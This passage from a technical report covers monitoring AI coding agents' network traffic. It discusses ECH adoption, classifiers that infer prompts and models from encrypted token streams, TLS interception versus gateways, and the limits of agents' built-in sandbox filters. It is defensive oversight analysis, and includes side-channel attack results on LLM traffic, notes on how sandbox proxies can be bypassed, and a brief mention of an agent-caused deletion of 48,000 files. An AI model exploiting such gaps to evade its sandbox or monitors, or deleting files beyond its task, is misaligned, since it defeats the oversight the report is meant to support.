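| Corrata, January to March 2025 | Connections from mobile devices | 0.06% used ECH successfully, according to secondary accounts |
| Merlach and colleagues, February 2025 | All QUIC connections | 59% carried the extension, mostly as a dummy |
| Merlach and colleagues, February 2025 | Connections to servers that support ECH | 1.96% carried a valid ECH message |
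| Hajda and colleagues, February 2025 | Domains | 8.2% published an ECH key |
| Hajda and colleagues, April to September 2025 | Firefox clients active on a given day | About one in five used ECH |

The 1.96% is a share of connections to servers that support ECH, not of the 59%, so the campus's overall rate of real use was even lower. The Firefox figure is high because a client counts if it makes even one ECH connection in a day. In the same statistics, dummy extensions outnumbered genuine ones over TCP by about a hundred to one. Corrata's figure probably reflects its mix of devices, since Apple's Safari has ECH disabled by default.

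ECH use can be much higher when the server supports it and the client receives the key. Lantern, a collection of research summaries, describes a 41-day trial in May and June 2025 in which 41% of logged accesses (1,660 of 4,074) used ECH. Visitors to a trial may not be typical, but the gap between 41% and the campus's 1.96% suggests that DNS was limiting ECH use on the campus.

ECH's availability depends heavily on Cloudflare, which accounted for 99.99% of the domains with keys after it turned ECH on by default for its free customers in 2024. *Measuring and Understanding ECH Deployment* (2025), from the internet censorship measurement project OONI, calls Cloudflare the main and perhaps only real deployment. But *Towards a Complete View of Encrypted Client Hello Deployments* (Schmidt and Wählisch, 2025) reports another large one at Meta. Scans of DNS records miss Meta's servers because they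 support ECH but don't publish the key in DNS.

An agent's command-line traffic may differ from its user's browser traffic in whether it uses ECH. Many command-line tools and scripting languages rely on the OpenSSL library, which lacked ECH in early 2026, according to Hajda and colleagues. Go's standard library already supported it. A software update can add ECH support without anyone deciding to adopt it. All the measurements in the table predate the final ECH standard, so use is probably higher now.

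### Inferring activity from sizes and timing

Packet sizes can reveal more about chatbot and agent traffic than about most web pages, because many services stream their replies. A model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the service sends each token or small group as soon as it is ready. The size of each encrypted record therefore reflects the length of the text in it, and the gaps between records reflect the speed of generation. *NetEcho* (2025) explains that an observer can learn a token's length if it is sent alone, but only the combined length if several tokens share a packet. Canale and Soulis report that Weiss and colleagues used such lengths to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and infer the topic of 53%.

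McDonald and Bar Or tested whether classifiers could pick out one topic using only the sizes and arrival times of encrypted records. They asked 28 hosted models 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, repeating each version 100 times, and mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that reaches 100% only if the classifier finds every target without a false alarm. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models, at 82% to 84%, and for Amazon's Nova models, at 71% to 78%, possibly because those services send tokens in larger groups.

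Other researchers have tried to identify models, tasks and agents. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran ten downloadable models on their own server and recorded 60,000 exchanges, using 60 prompts in six categories. They also recorded teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded traffic between users and 50 hosted agents, using prompts designed to trigger each agent's main functions.

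| Question | Possible answers | Accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is replying? (Pouryousef and colleagues) | 10 | 95.7% | 10% |
| What category of prompt did the user send? (Pouryousef and colleagues) | 6 | 67.4% | 16.7% |
| What task is a team of agents doing? (Pouryousef and colleagues) | 10 | 85% to 86% | 10% |
| Which agent is the user talking to? (Zhang and colleagues) | 50 | 86.7% | 2% |
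| What is the agent doing, such as searching the web or generating an image? (Zhang and colleagues) | 5 | 94.1% | 20% |

The table uses the detailed results from the body of the paper by Pouryousef and colleagues. The abstract gives higher figures for their three questions: 97.7%, 76.7% and up to 90.7%.

The category of prompt is probably the most useful of these answers for someone overseeing a coding agent, but it is also the least reliable. The classifier correctly identified only 52.8% of code-generation prompts, the lowest share of the six categories, and most often misclassified the rest as mathematics. Even when the classifier is right, the overseer learns only that someone asked for code.

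The results for agent teams are stronger, partly because a task produces a pattern of repeated requests, pauses and replies. Without any information about sizes and volumes, this pattern was still enough to identify the task 54% to 59% of the time. With sizes included, the task could be identified from one team member's traffic with 66.5% accuracy if the agents communicated directly and 78% if they worked through a central planner.

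### Accuracy outside the laboratory

All three studies used scripted prompts, and most of their tests were closed-world, meaning the right answer was always one the classifier had trained on. When Zhang and colleagues included agents that were absent from training, their median score for identifying an agent, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from above 0.85 to slightly above 0.80. Pouryousef and colleagues assumed that the observer could tell where each exchange began and ended, which is hard when several programs on one laptop use the same provider. They also recorded the agent teams on a server's loopback interface, which has no real network congestion.

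Fairly small changes in set-up reduced accuracy. One classifier's accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when it was trained on teams with one structure and tested on teams with the other. In a separate test, accuracy in identifying the model fell from 93.2% to between 75% and 89% when the researchers changed the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, and to 69.5% when they put extra instructions around the prompt. Agent harnesses add their own instructions to every request, so a classifier trained on bare prompts would have this problem from the start.

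Rare events are even harder to detect. McDonald and Bar Or project that with 17 models, an observer could find 5% to 20% of target conversations with no false alarms when there is one target for every 10,000 other conversations. Their sample is too small to support this. Even if they had tested all 11,716 unrelated questions and had no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1 in 3,900, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 10,000 ordinary conversations and one target would produce an average of two to three false alarms and 0.05 to 0.2 correct detections, so more than nine in ten alerts would be wrong. The true rate may be much lower. Some providers have added countermeasures since the researchers reported the problem to them.

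Classifiers can also fail when the underlying protocol changes. Website classifiers are a useful test of this, and they could also substitute for the server name that ECH hides. *Network Visibility in the Era of Encrypted Client Hello* (Plny and Pesek) proposes recognising an ECH connection by its resemblance to connections whose server names are readable, which depends on the two kinds of traffic staying similar.

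Encrypted connections are now moving to post-quantum key exchange, which protects recorded traffic against future quantum computers. The common version increases the client's key material from 32 to 1,216 bytes. A packet usually carries less than 1,500 bytes, so the larger ClientHello often needs two packets, which shifts the position of every packet after it. Li, Meng and colleagues visited 195 websites 120 times with each kind of key exchange and tested five classifiers (*The Colossus with Feet of Clay*, 2026).

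| Classifier | Trained and tested on older key exchange | Trained on older, tested on post-quantum | Trained and tested on post-quantum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUMUL | 77% | 19% | 77% |
| DF | 59% | 37% | 59% |
| Tik-Tok | 57% | 39% | 57% |
| ET-BERT | 93% | 63% | 93% |
| YaTC | 100% | 36% | 100% |

The last column shows that post-quantum traffic is no harder to classify once a classifier has trained on it. The failures came from out-of-date training. An organisation would have no obvious sign of them, because the classifier would keep producing answers. Its traffic is likely to be a mix of post-quantum and older key exchange for years. Li, Meng and colleagues found post-quantum key exchange on 50.3% of 2,060 popular websites. A 2026 survey of TLS servers, which shares the title *Mind the Gap* with the energy-sector study, found that it was the default on nearly half of its panel by March.

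This change may do less damage to classifiers of chatbot traffic. McDonald and Bar Or used only the records sent after the handshake, which a larger handshake does not change. But a new model version, a faster server or a different way of grouping tokens would change those records, and providers often make such changes.

Canale and Soulis add that this kind of analysis needs a capture point on the path and a trained model for each agent and provider, and that it produces only a probability. The result is reasonable for choosing which endpoints to examine more closely, but it is too uncertain to serve as evidence that an agent did a particular thing.

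### The dispute over hiding the server name

The privacy argument for ECH is that without it, everyone on the path can read the server name, including internet providers, governments and the operator of a café's wireless network. A list of visited sites can expose a person's habits and characteristics, and a censor can use the server name to block a particular service. ECH makes a site hard to distinguish from others at the same provider. A censor can still block all of them together. According to Hajda and colleagues, Russia does this by filtering Cloudflare's public name.

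ECH gives less privacy than its design suggests. Hajda and colleagues tested 150,778 domains in a browser and found 5,207 cases in which the main site used ECH but a related address, such as the one for its images, repeatedly failed to and so exposed the name. Traffic patterns can also reveal information about users. Zhang and colleagues guessed which of 12 occupational groups people belonged to from the mix of agents each person used. For 49 real participants, the correct group was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time. An employer that analyses its agents' traffic this closely may learn things about its staff that it had no reason to collect.

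Network operators object to Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) because they use the server name for protection. *Encrypted Client Hello Deployment Considerations* (Campling, Taddei and Edwards, 2026), an independent draft and not an agreed standard, describes effects on threat detection, security controls and content filtering, especially in schools, companies and public networks. Corrata's *Is a new privacy protocol helping malicious actors more than internet users?* argues that widespread ECH would severely limit companies' ability to identify and block malicious domains. Corrata sells threat detection, but when it announced the low 2025 figures, it advised defenders "to prepare rather than panic".

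The objection is weakest for a company that manages its own endpoints, because it can still log domain names at its resolver and on the machines. Schools, public networks and company guest networks often have no control over the devices that connect to them. If a visitor's laptop is running an agent on a company's guest network, the operator may see little more than the address of a hosting provider.

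## Deciding whether and where to decrypt agent traffic

Metadata can't show what an agent sent to an approved address. An organisation that needs the contents can intercept the agent's encrypted connections or configure the agent to send its model calls through a server the organisation runs. Both options give another party access to prompts, source code and sometimes passwords. Decryption is therefore worth that exposure only for questions the organisation can answer from the contents, which excludes many questions about what an agent did to its own machine.

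### How interception works

An observer who copies a TLS handshake cannot compute the keys, so an inspecting device has to take part in the handshake. De Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot (2020), in *A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations*, call the usual method session splitting.

1. An administrator creates a root certificate and a matching private key. The private key goes on the inspecting device, and the certificate goes into the list of trusted roots on each endpoint.
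2. A program on the endpoint tries to connect to a website or model provider. The connection reaches the device instead, because the device sits on the path or because the endpoint uses it as a proxy.
3. The device opens its own TLS connection to the real server and checks the server's certificate.
4. The device makes a new certificate on the fly. It contains the server's name and a public key that belongs to the device, and the device signs it with the root's private key.
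5. The program checks this certificate. The name is correct and the signature leads to a trusted root, so the program completes the handshake with the device.
6. Two connections now exist, each with its own keys. The device decrypts what arrives on one, inspects the plaintext and encrypts it again for the other.

The program never receives the server's real certificate, so it must rely on the device to check that certificate and to keep the connection between the device and the server secure. Some products have done this badly.

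Interception also requires control over the endpoint, because someone has to install the root certificate there. A few operators avoided this step by using signing certificates that browsers already trusted. According to de Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot, browser and operating system vendors penalised the certificate authorities responsible. A company can therefore intercept traffic from its own laptops but not from a visitor's.

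Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) doesn't prevent interception on a managed laptop. The inspecting device ignores the encrypted extension and completes the handshake under the public name. Under the ECH standard, a client that accepts the device's certificate can then retry without ECH, which lets the device read the real server name.

### Filter, intercepting proxy or gateway

An organisation can also leave TLS intact and filter by destination, or it can run a gateway for model calls. An administrator sets the agent's model address to a server inside the organisation, which forwards each request to the provider. As with interception, there are two connections, and the traffic is in plaintext on the server between them. But the server uses its own name instead of impersonating the provider, and the endpoint doesn't need a root certificate that could authenticate any website.

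| | Destination filter | Intercepting proxy | Gateway for model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator can read | Addresses, usually hostnames, times and volumes | The contents of every connection it decrypts | Prompts, tool calls and returned results |
| What stays hidden | All contents | Exempted connections and anything that stays on the machine | Connections that the agent's tools open to other services |
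| Certificate the agent receives | The real server's | One the proxy made | The gateway's own |
| Whom the organisation has to trust | The filter's operator, with a list of destinations, and every approved service | The proxy's operator, with all the plaintext and a key that can impersonate any site to the endpoints | The gateway's operator, with the model exchange and often the provider's API key |

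A gateway covers only the agents configured to use it. An unapproved agent will contact its provider directly, so the organisation still needs a destination filter to block or report these connections.

Even a correctly configured agent may contact the provider outside the gateway. Anthropic lists two cases for Claude Code. Before the agent fetches a web page, it sends a domain safety check to Anthropic's servers unless an administrator turns the check off. The check for whether fast mode is available also always goes directly to Anthropic. An administrator who blocks the provider's address should expect to lose or reconfigure such features.

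Coverage can also depend on how the agent starts. Claude Code's background agents run under a separate supervisor process, which inherits its environment from whichever terminal started it first. If a developer sets the proxy only in another terminal, the background agents don't receive the setting, and the developer gets no warning. Anthropic recommends putting network settings in a settings file so that they apply to every background session.

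### What decrypted model traffic adds

In the earlier coding session, decryption would let a reviewer read the instructions and reports for seven of the 13 actions, but not check what those actions did.

Suppose the model's reply contains the command `rm -r build`, which deletes the folder `build`. A successful deletion usually prints nothing, so the result in the next request may be just an empty output and a success code. The reviewer then knows that the model asked for the deletion and that the harness reported success, but not which files the folder contained or whether it held links to folders elsewhere.

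Pointers of that kind caused the loss of 48,000 files in September 2026. A reviewer who saw only the decrypted exchange could easily have approved the instruction to clean up a test copy.

| In the plaintext | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A tool call in the model's reply | The model requested an action | Whether the harness carried it out |
| A tool result in the next request | What the harness reported to the model | Everything the program did without printing it |
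| A file's text in a prompt | The provider received that text | Whether the file has changed since |
| A summary of earlier rounds | What the model had to work with afterwards | The exact calls that the summary replaced |

Decrypted model traffic is much stronger evidence of what an agent disclosed to the model provider than of what it did locally. If a prompt contains a customer list or an access key, the traffic alone proves that the agent sent it. An organisation mainly worried about disclosure therefore has a good reason to read this traffic, but the traffic is much less useful to one mainly worried about deleted files and changed settings.

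To use the decrypted traffic, an analyst has to match tool calls with their results. Model APIs generally attach an identifier to each call and repeat it in the result. A call without a result may mean that the user refused permission, the session ended early or the command is still running. Approval decisions are often missing from the exchange, so the analyst has to get them from the harness's own log.

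Storage needs some planning, because a harness may resend the whole conversation every round. If each round adds 2 kilobytes, the upload in round *k* is 2*k* kilobytes, and the total after *n* rounds is

2 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *n*(*n* + 1) kilobytes

After 100 rounds the harness has uploaded 10,100 kilobytes, of which only 200 are distinct. A recorder that stores every request in full keeps about 50 copies of the average item, including any passwords. It is better to store each item once and note which requests repeated it.

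The recorder must also be able to decode the formats the agent uses. Claude Code can compress its requests, and Anthropic provides a setting to turn compression off for inspection proxies that mishandle it. Codex can stream over WebSocket, which keeps one connection open for many messages, so a product that logs only the opening request will miss most of the conversation. Some providers also separately encrypt parts of the model's reasoning, and the inspecting device cannot decrypt those parts.

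### What the agents' own filters inspect

Several coding agents come with a network filter, which a buyer could easily assume reads the contents of traffic. The table uses Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* for Codex, Docker's *Network policies* for its agent sandboxes, and GitHub's guide to the firewall around its Copilot agent.

| Filter and date of documentation | Traffic it covers | What its rules use | Limits the supplier states |
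|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sandbox, October 2026 | Shell commands and the processes they start | Hostname | Off by default; the web-fetching tool, local MCP servers and hooks run outside it |
| Codex network proxy, June 2026 | Programs that the agent's commands start | Hostname and type of address | Off by default; its check for misleading DNS answers is "best-effort" |
| Docker sandbox, March 2026 | All HTTP and HTTPS traffic from the sandbox | Hostname, port and address | Does not inspect content; allows most of the internet by default |
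| GitHub Copilot firewall, August 2026 | Processes started through the agent's Bash tool | Domain, or web address with a path | Does not cover MCP servers or set-up steps; sophisticated attacks may get past it |

A proxy can decrypt traffic without inspecting its content, as the one in Docker's sandbox does. It decrypts HTTPS by default, using a certificate authority that the sandbox trusts, so that it can enforce rules and add login credentials to requests. But none of its rules apply to the content, and its log contains only the host, the matching rule, the time of the last request and a count, so a reviewer cannot read the requests themselves. In Docker's sample log, one sandbox made 25 permitted requests: 15 to Anthropic's API, eight to a package registry and two to a GitHub address.

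Docker uses "allowlist mode" for a policy that permits everything except listed destinations, and "denylist mode" for one that blocks everything except listed destinations. Most security staff would expect the opposite, so an auditor should read the rules and not just the mode's name.

By default, the Claude Code proxy does not decrypt TLS traffic and decides which connections to allow based on the hostname the client supplies. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may therefore be able to reach hosts outside the approved list, and that approving a broad domain such as github.com can let data leave the sandbox. An experimental setting makes the proxy decrypt traffic but adds no content filtering.

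The experimental setting is meant to protect credentials. The sandboxed command receives a placeholder instead of a real access token, and the proxy replaces the placeholder with the token in requests to approved hosts. The proxy must decrypt these requests to read and change them. In this case, decryption reduces what an agent could leak, because the agent's commands never hold the token.

For organisations that need stronger guarantees, Anthropic recommends replacing the built-in proxy with one that inspects TLS traffic, and installing the new proxy's certificate inside the sandbox. After that change, Claude Code's own domain lists, approval prompts and local-address checks no longer apply to the traffic. The new proxy has to do all the filtering, so an administrator who installs one that only logs traffic will unintentionally remove the old rules.

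Codex has a mode that allows only HTTP methods meant for reading. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Network Proxy* that the proxy cannot read the method inside an encrypted tunnel unless an optional decryption feature is on. The GitHub firewall raises a similar issue because an administrator can approve a single path on an HTTPS site, and a filter that reads only server names could not enforce that rule.

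When GitHub's firewall blocks a request, Copilot's pull request shows the address and the command that tried to reach it. Most network logs lack this feature, which connects the network event to an action by the agent. Making that connection from a boundary log is very hard.

OpenAI's account of its own practice suggests how much an organisation can control and record without reading other services' traffic. OpenAI (2026) describes letting Codex reach approved destinations, blocking certain others and requiring approval for unfamiliar domains. It also forces Codex to log in to OpenAI's enterprise workspace, which deals with the problem of personal and company accounts sharing an address. To see the contents of Codex's activity, OpenAI uses logs that Codex exports, which include prompts, approvals, tool results and the proxy's decisions. Because OpenAI is the model provider, it has less reason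 to worry about the model traffic than a customer does.

### The NSA's warnings about interception

The US National Security Agency (NSA) published *Managing Risk from Transport Layer Security Inspection* in November 2019. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, recommended it to administrators in *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory*. The NSA accepts that inspection can help defenders but describes four ways it creates new risks. The table pairs them with countermeasures.

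| Risk | How it arises | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Downgraded connections | The device negotiates each connection separately, so the outer one may use a weaker version or cipher than the client would have accepted | Refuse old versions, weak ciphers and invalid certificates on the outer connection |
| Abuse of the signing authority | Whoever controls the root's private key can make certificates for any site, and the endpoints will accept them | Protect the key, limit which endpoints trust the root and watch for unexpected certificates |
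| One device with all the plaintext | An attacker can break into the device instead of attacking each endpoint or service | Keep decrypted traffic on an isolated network segment and restrict which tools receive it |
| Misuse by administrators | Staff who run the device can capture passwords and private data | Give each administrator few rights and have a separate auditor review changes |

CISA's *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security* advises organisations that have decided they need inspection to verify that the product checks certificates correctly. This matters more with agents, because a person at a browser might notice a strange address or an odd-looking page, whereas a build tool continues once it receives a valid certificate from the inspecting device.

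The NSA also advises organisations to decrypt traffic only once. A second inspecting device receives the same contents as the first, so it adds little protection but gives attackers and insiders another place to find plaintext. It also makes faults harder to diagnose, because only the outermost device receives the server's real certificate and every other party has to rely on that device's check of it.

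An organisation could break this rule without noticing. Suppose a developer runs an agent in a Docker sandbox, which decrypts HTTPS on the laptop, and the company's cloud gateway then decrypts the same traffic. Each system is configured sensibly, but together they inspect the traffic twice. The security team would have to turn off decryption for that traffic in one of them.

Installing the root certificate only inside the agent's container reduces several of these risks. Someone who steals the signing key can then forge certificates that programs in the container will accept, but the developer's browser will reject them. The signing key should stay outside the container, where the agent's commands can't read it. Claude Code and Docker both run their proxies outside the sandbox.

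### What stops working

Interception breaks programs that need a direct connection to the real server. The clearest example is a program that pins certificates. It accepts only particular keys for a service, so it rejects the inspecting device's certificate even if the endpoint trusts the root. The organisation can exempt that service from interception or do without the program.

Inspection can also break connections to services that require client certificates. The client proves its identity to these services by signing part of the handshake with its private key. The signature is valid only for that handshake, and the inspecting device has a separate handshake with the server, so it can't reuse the signature. The device could authenticate only if the organisation gave it the client's private key, which would make it an even more attractive target. A gateway avoids this problem because the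 agent's connection is meant to end there. Claude Code can present a client certificate to a gateway, and the gateway can use different credentials with the provider.

Programs that keep their own lists of trusted roots are probably the most frequent source of trouble with agents. Cato Networks, which sells an inspection service, describes developer tools such as Claude Code rejecting its certificates even though the operating system trusted them. According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, Claude Code trusts both its bundled list and the operating system's by default, but copies running on older versions of Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside a browser, can't read the system's list.

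One product can have several such lists. *Codex CLI Behind TLS-Inspecting Proxies* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex handled certificates separately for login, API calls and streaming until a release in spring 2026. A user could therefore log in and still be unable to work. Anthropic's instructions for Claude Science, its research application, require two certificate files on some systems. The application adds the contents of its file to the public roots, so that file needs only the company's root. The file for package downloads replaces the public roots, so it has to contain them as well as the company's. If an administrator uses the application's file for both purposes, downloads from uninspected public sites can fail.

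When an organisation runs its own package mirror, Claude Science contacts the mirror directly and never through the outbound proxy, so a monitor at the proxy would have no record of those packages. The organisation would need to check the mirror's request log instead.

Fixes for certificate errors can do more damage than the errors themselves. On macOS, tools such as GitHub's command-line program may fail certificate checks inside Claude Code's sandbox. One documented remedy is to run the tool outside the sandbox, where it has the user's full access and stored logins. Developers under pressure may also turn off certificate checking entirely, which clears the error but removes the protection. Before an organisation turns on inspection, it should test login, model calls, streaming, package installation, updates and background sessions separately, since each may use different settings.

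### Exemptions and privacy

Every inspection system needs a list of exemptions, typically for services with pinned certificates and for sensitive categories such as banking and health. The system filters exempted connections only by destination. According to Docker's documentation, its proxy can't inspect the content of these connections, add credentials to them or detect some attempts to disguise their destination. If an administrator exempts github.com to get one tool working, the proxy also can't inspect anything else the agent does there.

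The safest exemption from decryption covers one host for one group of machines, and has a stated reason and an end date. The log should still record each exempt connection and mark it as exempt. Otherwise a reviewer may see no findings and assume the content was checked.

Privacy duties depend on the country and the type of data. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of an employee's right to private life after his employer had monitored his messages. The Romanian courts had not determined whether the employer had warned him in advance, and had not properly considered how intrusive the monitoring was. EU data protection law also requires a legal basis for handling personal data and limits collection to what is necessary for the purpose. An employer that decrypts agent traffic should tell its staff, state the purpose and set a date for deleting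 the records.

Agent traffic can contain far more personal data than its purpose suggests. A prompt may include a customer's complaint, a colleague's performance review or anything else in a file the agent opened. OpenAI's documentation warns that prompts can include source code and sensitive data, and Codex leaves prompt text out of its exported logs unless an administrator chooses to include it. An organisation that records the full model exchange at a proxy would collect the text that Codex leaves out by default.

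Separating agents' traffic from people's traffic also helps here. A proxy that serves only agent containers doesn't decrypt people's banking sessions or medical bookings, so it needs a shorter exemption list and a narrower justification.

De Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot found no documented requirement in the payment card standard PCI DSS or the American electricity sector's security rules that encryption with TLS 1.3 would prevent a company from meeting. They were checking the claim, made by some security teams, that industry rules leave them no choice but to decrypt traffic. Both sets of rules have changed since 2020, but the check is easy to repeat by asking anyone who cites a rule to point to the clause.

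### NIST's work on visibility under TLS 1.3

For years, many companies decrypted traffic to their own servers without intercepting it. In an older key exchange that TLS 1.2 allowed, the client chose a secret and encrypted it with the server's public key. A monitor with a copy of the server's private key could recover the secret from a recording and decrypt the session. Anybody who stole the key could do the same to years of recordings. TLS 1.3 removed this method and requires fresh keys for key exchange, so the server's private key can no longer decrypt recorded sessions, a property called forward secrecy.

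The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worked with banks and suppliers on replacements, and Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2025) published the final guide that September. An earlier draft, *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* (Souppaya, Polk and colleagues, 2024), sorts the options into four groups: logging on the endpoints, managing keys differently, placing middleboxes (inspecting devices between client and server) in the network, and analysing traffic without decryption. The project built working examples of the key management and middlebox options.

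In the key-management approach, the organisation gives the monitor temporary keys instead of the server's permanent private key. In one version, called bounded-lifetime keys, the server reuses a key pair for a limited period, during which an authorised monitor also has a copy. Another version stores each session's keys for later use. The monitor sits outside the path between client and server, where it records the encrypted traffic and decrypts it when necessary. It therefore needs no forged certificates, and a fault in it doesn't interrupt the service.

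NIST's *Risk and Compliance Management*, a chapter of the guide, warns that a machine with a session's traffic keys can read everything in the session and alter it. It therefore recommends encrypting stored keys and strictly controlling access to them. NIST would also limit key reuse to protected data centres, because reusing keys on the public internet would let outsiders link a user's connections.

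The guide has limited value for agents that use hosted models. NIST's *Now Available*, which announces the final version, gives the guide's scope as application servers inside an organisation's own data centres. A customer can't make OpenAI or Anthropic hand over session keys, so its options for that traffic are interception, a gateway or logging on the endpoint. The guide does apply if the organisation runs the model on its own server. But that server already holds each prompt in plaintext, so logging there is usually simpler than decrypting the traffic.

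Some engineers reject decryption in the network. In *NIST*, a message to the IETF's TLS mailing list about the 2024 draft, Preuß Mattsson argues that monitoring should happen at the endpoints, with authenticated access to as little data as possible. NIST's risk chapter makes the opposing case that many companies have old systems no endpoint product supports, and that skilled attackers often begin by disabling endpoint tools, so a network record is a useful check on a machine that may be misreporting. The first objection is weak for coding agents, because they are new software that can usually export logs. The second still applies to an agent that runs with administrator rights.

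Staying on TLS 1.2 only postpones the problem. US government systems must support TLS 1.3 by 2 January 2030, and no earlier version will get post-quantum encryption, according to *TLS 1.3 & Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Stanger, 2026), a presentation by an NSA official. A company that keeps TLS 1.2 to monitor traffic also leaves its recorded traffic exposed to future quantum computers.

### Questions that decide the choice

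Stanger asks anyone considering decryption whether monitoring is needed and how its risks can be limited. For agents, these questions break down into more specific ones.

- **What would somebody do differently after reading the contents?** If the aim is to keep agents away from unapproved services, a destination filter is enough. If nobody has time to review prompts, recording them creates a store of secrets with no benefit.
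- **Where would the evidence be?** Text sent to a model provider is in the model exchange, so a gateway can record it. A file uploaded to the wrong account on a code host is in another connection, which requires interception or the host's audit log. A deleted folder is on the disk, and calls for a record made on the endpoint.
- **Who controls the agent's configuration?** A gateway suits company agents with managed settings. Unapproved agents won't use it, and on a device the organisation doesn't manage, interception is not available either.
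- **Can the agent's traffic be kept apart from people's?** If agents run in their own containers, the root certificate can stay there. If they run on ordinary laptops under the user's account, the organisation would have to decrypt much more than it wants to read.
- **Does another device already decrypt this traffic?** If so, it should provide the record, or stop decrypting before a second device starts.
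- **What happens when inspection fails?** The connection can stop, which interrupts work, or continue without inspection, which leaves a gap in the record. Someone should choose between these in advance for each type of service.

A company whose agents use a hosted model can reasonably start with destination rules at each agent's container and a gateway for model calls. It can wait to intercept other connections until it has identified a specific kind of upload that it needs to read and can't find in the receiving service's own log.

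## How far interception products have weakened security

An inspecting device checks the real server's certificate and negotiates the encryption on the outer connection in place of the programs behind it. Researchers found that many such devices did both jobs worse than an ordinary browser. The largest measurement dates from 2015 and 2016, and the most thorough test of company gateways from 2017 and 2018, so they are better evidence of how interception fails than of how often current products fail.

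### Detecting interception from the server

Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, measured interception from the server's end. Browsers identify themselves in the User-Agent header of every web request. A proxy usually passes this header on unchanged, but it sends its own ClientHello because it opens its own connection to the server. If the header identifies the browser as Firefox but the ClientHello offers a cipher that Firefox has never supported, another program made the connection.

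The researchers collected 874 handshake fingerprints from browsers on different systems and wrote rules for what each of the four main browsers could produce. For example, none of them had ever supported the Heartbeat extension, so a ClientHello that offered it was evidence of a proxy. They didn't count a missing cipher as evidence, because users can turn ciphers off. They then applied the rules to 7.75 billion handshakes at three services.

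| Service | Period | How they collected handshakes | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | February 2016 | A monitor on the path to a server that only certain Firefox versions contact | 4.0% |
| Popular shopping sites | August and September 2015 | An invisible image on the sites' pages | 6.2% |
| Cloudflare | May 2016 | A random 0.5% of connections, later narrowed to large US networks | 10.9% |

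The Cloudflare data needed the most cleaning. The raw interception rate was 31%, but a script that pretends to be a browser causes the same mismatch as a proxy. The researchers dropped any handshake that appeared with fewer than 50 different User-Agent headers and kept only American networks that mainly serve end users. They still warn that abuse may inflate the result.

Earlier studies had found much less interception. A 2014 study found it in 0.2% of connections to Facebook. For *TLS Proxies* (2016), O'Neill, Ruoti and colleagues ran a small measuring program inside online advertisements and found that 11,764 of 2.9 million connections, or 0.41%, were proxied. Both studies relied on Flash, which most mobile devices did not support, and the 2014 study may have missed companies that inspect traffic but block Facebook.

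Cloudflare repeated the measurement in March 2019. Fisher and Valenta's *Monsters in the Middleboxes* reports a rate of 11.3% when counted in a way comparable with the earlier 10.9%, and 18.6% when counting only requests from recognisable browsers. Interception was therefore about as common as before. None of these rates covers agents, because the method requires knowing what handshake the named browser should produce, and most of an agent's connections don't come from a browser.

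### Grades for 12 company middleboxes

Durumeric and colleagues also tested 12 company middleboxes with their default settings in early 2016 and graded the connection each one made to a website.

| Grade | Meaning | Middleboxes |
|---|---|---|
| A | As secure as a modern browser | Blue Coat |
| B | Not ideal, but open to no known attack | None |
| C | Open to a known attack, or offers RC4, an old and weak cipher | Barracuda, Forcepoint, Fortinet, Juniper, Sophos, Untangle |
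| F | An attacker on the path could intercept and decrypt the connection | A10, Check Point, Cisco, Microsoft, WebTitan |

Eleven of the 12 weakened connections, and five introduced severe flaws. Blue Coat's device avoided this by copying the browser's own list of ciphers.

The five F grades had two causes. A10 and Cisco offered export ciphers, which were deliberately weakened to satisfy old American export rules. The other three did not check certificates properly. Check Point's device accepted expired ones, WebTitan's checks were broken, and Microsoft's device did not check at all.

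An export cipher in a gateway is dangerous only if the server accepts it too. In 2015 nearly 37% of servers with browser-trusted certificates did, but a server with modern settings refuses it. A website can't protect a client whose gateway skips the certificate check, because the attacker's server takes the website's place and the real one may never receive a connection.

Bad defaults were hard to correct. Cisco's device let administrators choose which ciphers to permit, but only through an undocumented text box with no list of options. The researchers suspect that designs like this contributed to the poor settings they found in real traffic.

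### What interception did to real connections

For each intercepted connection, the researchers compared the grade of the browser named in the header with the grade of the handshake that reached the server. "Severely broken" in the table means the handshake got an F.

| Intercepted connections | More secure | Less secure | Severely broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox updates | 0.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% |
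| Shopping sites, all | 4.1% | 26.5% | 17.7% |
| Shopping sites, company middleboxes only | 0.9% | 62.3% | 58.1% |
| Cloudflare | 14.0% | 45.3% | 16.0% |

The totals come from a more detailed table of grade changes. This is the part for Cloudflare, in percentages of intercepted connections.

| Grade that reached the server | Browser's own grade was A | Was B | Was C | Was F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
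| A | 17.3 | 0.0 | 9.4 | 0.8 |
| B | 1.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 29.7 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 0.4 |
| F | 10.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

The cells below the diagonal are connections that got worse, and the cells above it are connections that improved:

less secure = 1.1 + 29.7 + 10.0 + 4.5 = 45.3%

more secure = 9.4 + 3.3 + 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 14.0%

About 109 in every 1,000 American connections to Cloudflare were intercepted. Interception made about 49 of those less secure and 15 more secure.

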